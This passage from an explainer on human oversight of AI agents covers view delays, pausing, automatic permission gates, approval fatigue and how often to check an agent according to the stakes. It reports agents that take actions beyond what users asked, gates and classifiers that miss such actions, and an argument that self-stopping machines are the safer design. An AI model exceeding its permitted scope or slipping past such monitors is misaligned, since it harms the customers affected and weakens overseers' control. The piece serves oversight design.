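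An agent's work can also be harder to reverse than it looks. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring saved files doesn't recall a message or undo a release that followed from them. Only 2 of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described how to recover from an agent's actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist. The shop can therefore tolerate a delayed view of the agent's own workspace, but not of steps that reach customers, such as refunds, emails and releases.

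### Pausing the agent

An employee who sees something odd can also pause the agent before investigating. Deciding to pause takes less time than deciding to cancel, because a pause is easier to reverse and so requires less certainty. Once the agent has stopped and the screen has refreshed, the view of the agent's own work stays accurate until the agent resumes.

But while the agent is paused, customers continue to place orders, colleagues edit the same files, and requests already sent to the card company still arrive. After an hour's pause, the list of orders due for a refund may be wrong. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore proposes checking held actions against the current state before they run. It also proposes holding only the steps that depend on the questionable one, so the shop's agent could continue improving the refund page while a refund waits.

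### Gates that don't wait for a person

The argument also depends on the assumption that a person must stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues instead that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. An automatic gate removes nearly all of the view delay and decision time because it checks actions before they run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a gate. A second model checks riskier actions, such as most commands and web requests. File reads and edits within the project skip this check, partly because developers can review the edits through version control. In Anthropic's tests, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly treated something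 the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

A gate that misses one dangerous action in six still needs an overseer, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The gate also needs current information. Anthropic's gate now receives the current status of the Git project before a command that could discard unsaved work. If that status were ten minutes old, the gate could make the same mistake as a person looking at an outdated screen.

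### The cost of asking about everything

The shop could keep the employee from relying on an outdated view by having the agent stop before every action, show the current state, and wait for approval. If the agent acts every two seconds and each approval takes eight, the work takes five times as long. If the agent asks about only one action in 20, the work takes 20% longer. A rule that cancels an approval after any change also blocks harmless work, as snapshot locking did in the EffectGuard tests.

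The more serious problem is that people stop reading. They then no longer act on what the view shows, so the argument's first premise fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands.

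Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because plans are rarer and give them more to judge.

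Other evidence points the same way:

- In the study by Yu and colleagues, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, while written comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which the researchers couldn't measure.
- Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those asked about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click "every 10 seconds".
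- Of 290 reports about agents and files collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Some did so to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

Fewer approval requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, 7 of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of the excessive actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.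 Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Setting the refresh rate by the stakes

The inequality also gives the longest view delay that a particular action allows:

longest view delay = time to irreversible harm − decision time − stopping time.

With 20 seconds to decide and 5 to stop, the shop's limits might look like this:

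| Action | Time until nobody can undo it | Longest view delay |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code on the agent's own branch | 4 hours, when the code goes live | Nearly 4 hours |
| Sending a refund that the gateway holds for 2 minutes | 120 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Emailing a customer | 1 second | None is short enough |

The email needs either approval before it goes out or a holding period like the one for refunds. If the shop held emails for two minutes, the employee could stop a wrong one even if the screen were a minute behind. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system but sets no deadline, so companies have to work out such limits themselves.

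A fixed refresh every five seconds would be far more frequent than the code needs but too slow for the email. Suppose the agent performs 1,000 actions in 2,000 seconds, and ten of them could do lasting harm. The fixed rate requires 400 readings for each panel. Refreshing once a minute, with an extra reading before each of the ten risky actions, requires 43. Fewer readings can also keep the view more current, because updates get older while they wait in a queue. If the agent also asks for approval only before risky actions, the employee gets ten requests instead of 1,000.

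In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they already checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Companies can also confine routine work to a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent may act without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that this reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%, but it works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

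*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to time checks by comparing how long a check takes with the expected time needed to find a mistake later and redo the work. In simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game, 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with these checks than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred them. The study didn't compare them with checks at fixed intervals, and it measured lost time, not irreversible harm. An action that can't be undone should have a check immediately before it, even if a mistake is unlikely.

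Setting the rate by the stakes depends on classifying each action correctly. Yan also built a program that used a language model to classify tools by their descriptions. In a test where the user had forbidden a whole category, such as deleting, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. If the shop's software made this kind of mistake, the overseer would see an old view of a risky action and wouldn't be asked to approve it. The shop should therefore treat an action as risky if the software can't classify it.

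The shop also has to measure its own delays. The employee could run a drill on a test copy of the payment service, with the agent starting to send wrong refunds at an unannounced time. The shop would record when the first wrong refund appeared on the screen, when the employee clicked "stop", and when the last subagent finished. After several drills, it should base the limits in its table on the slowest times, since an average would be too short for about half of real cases.
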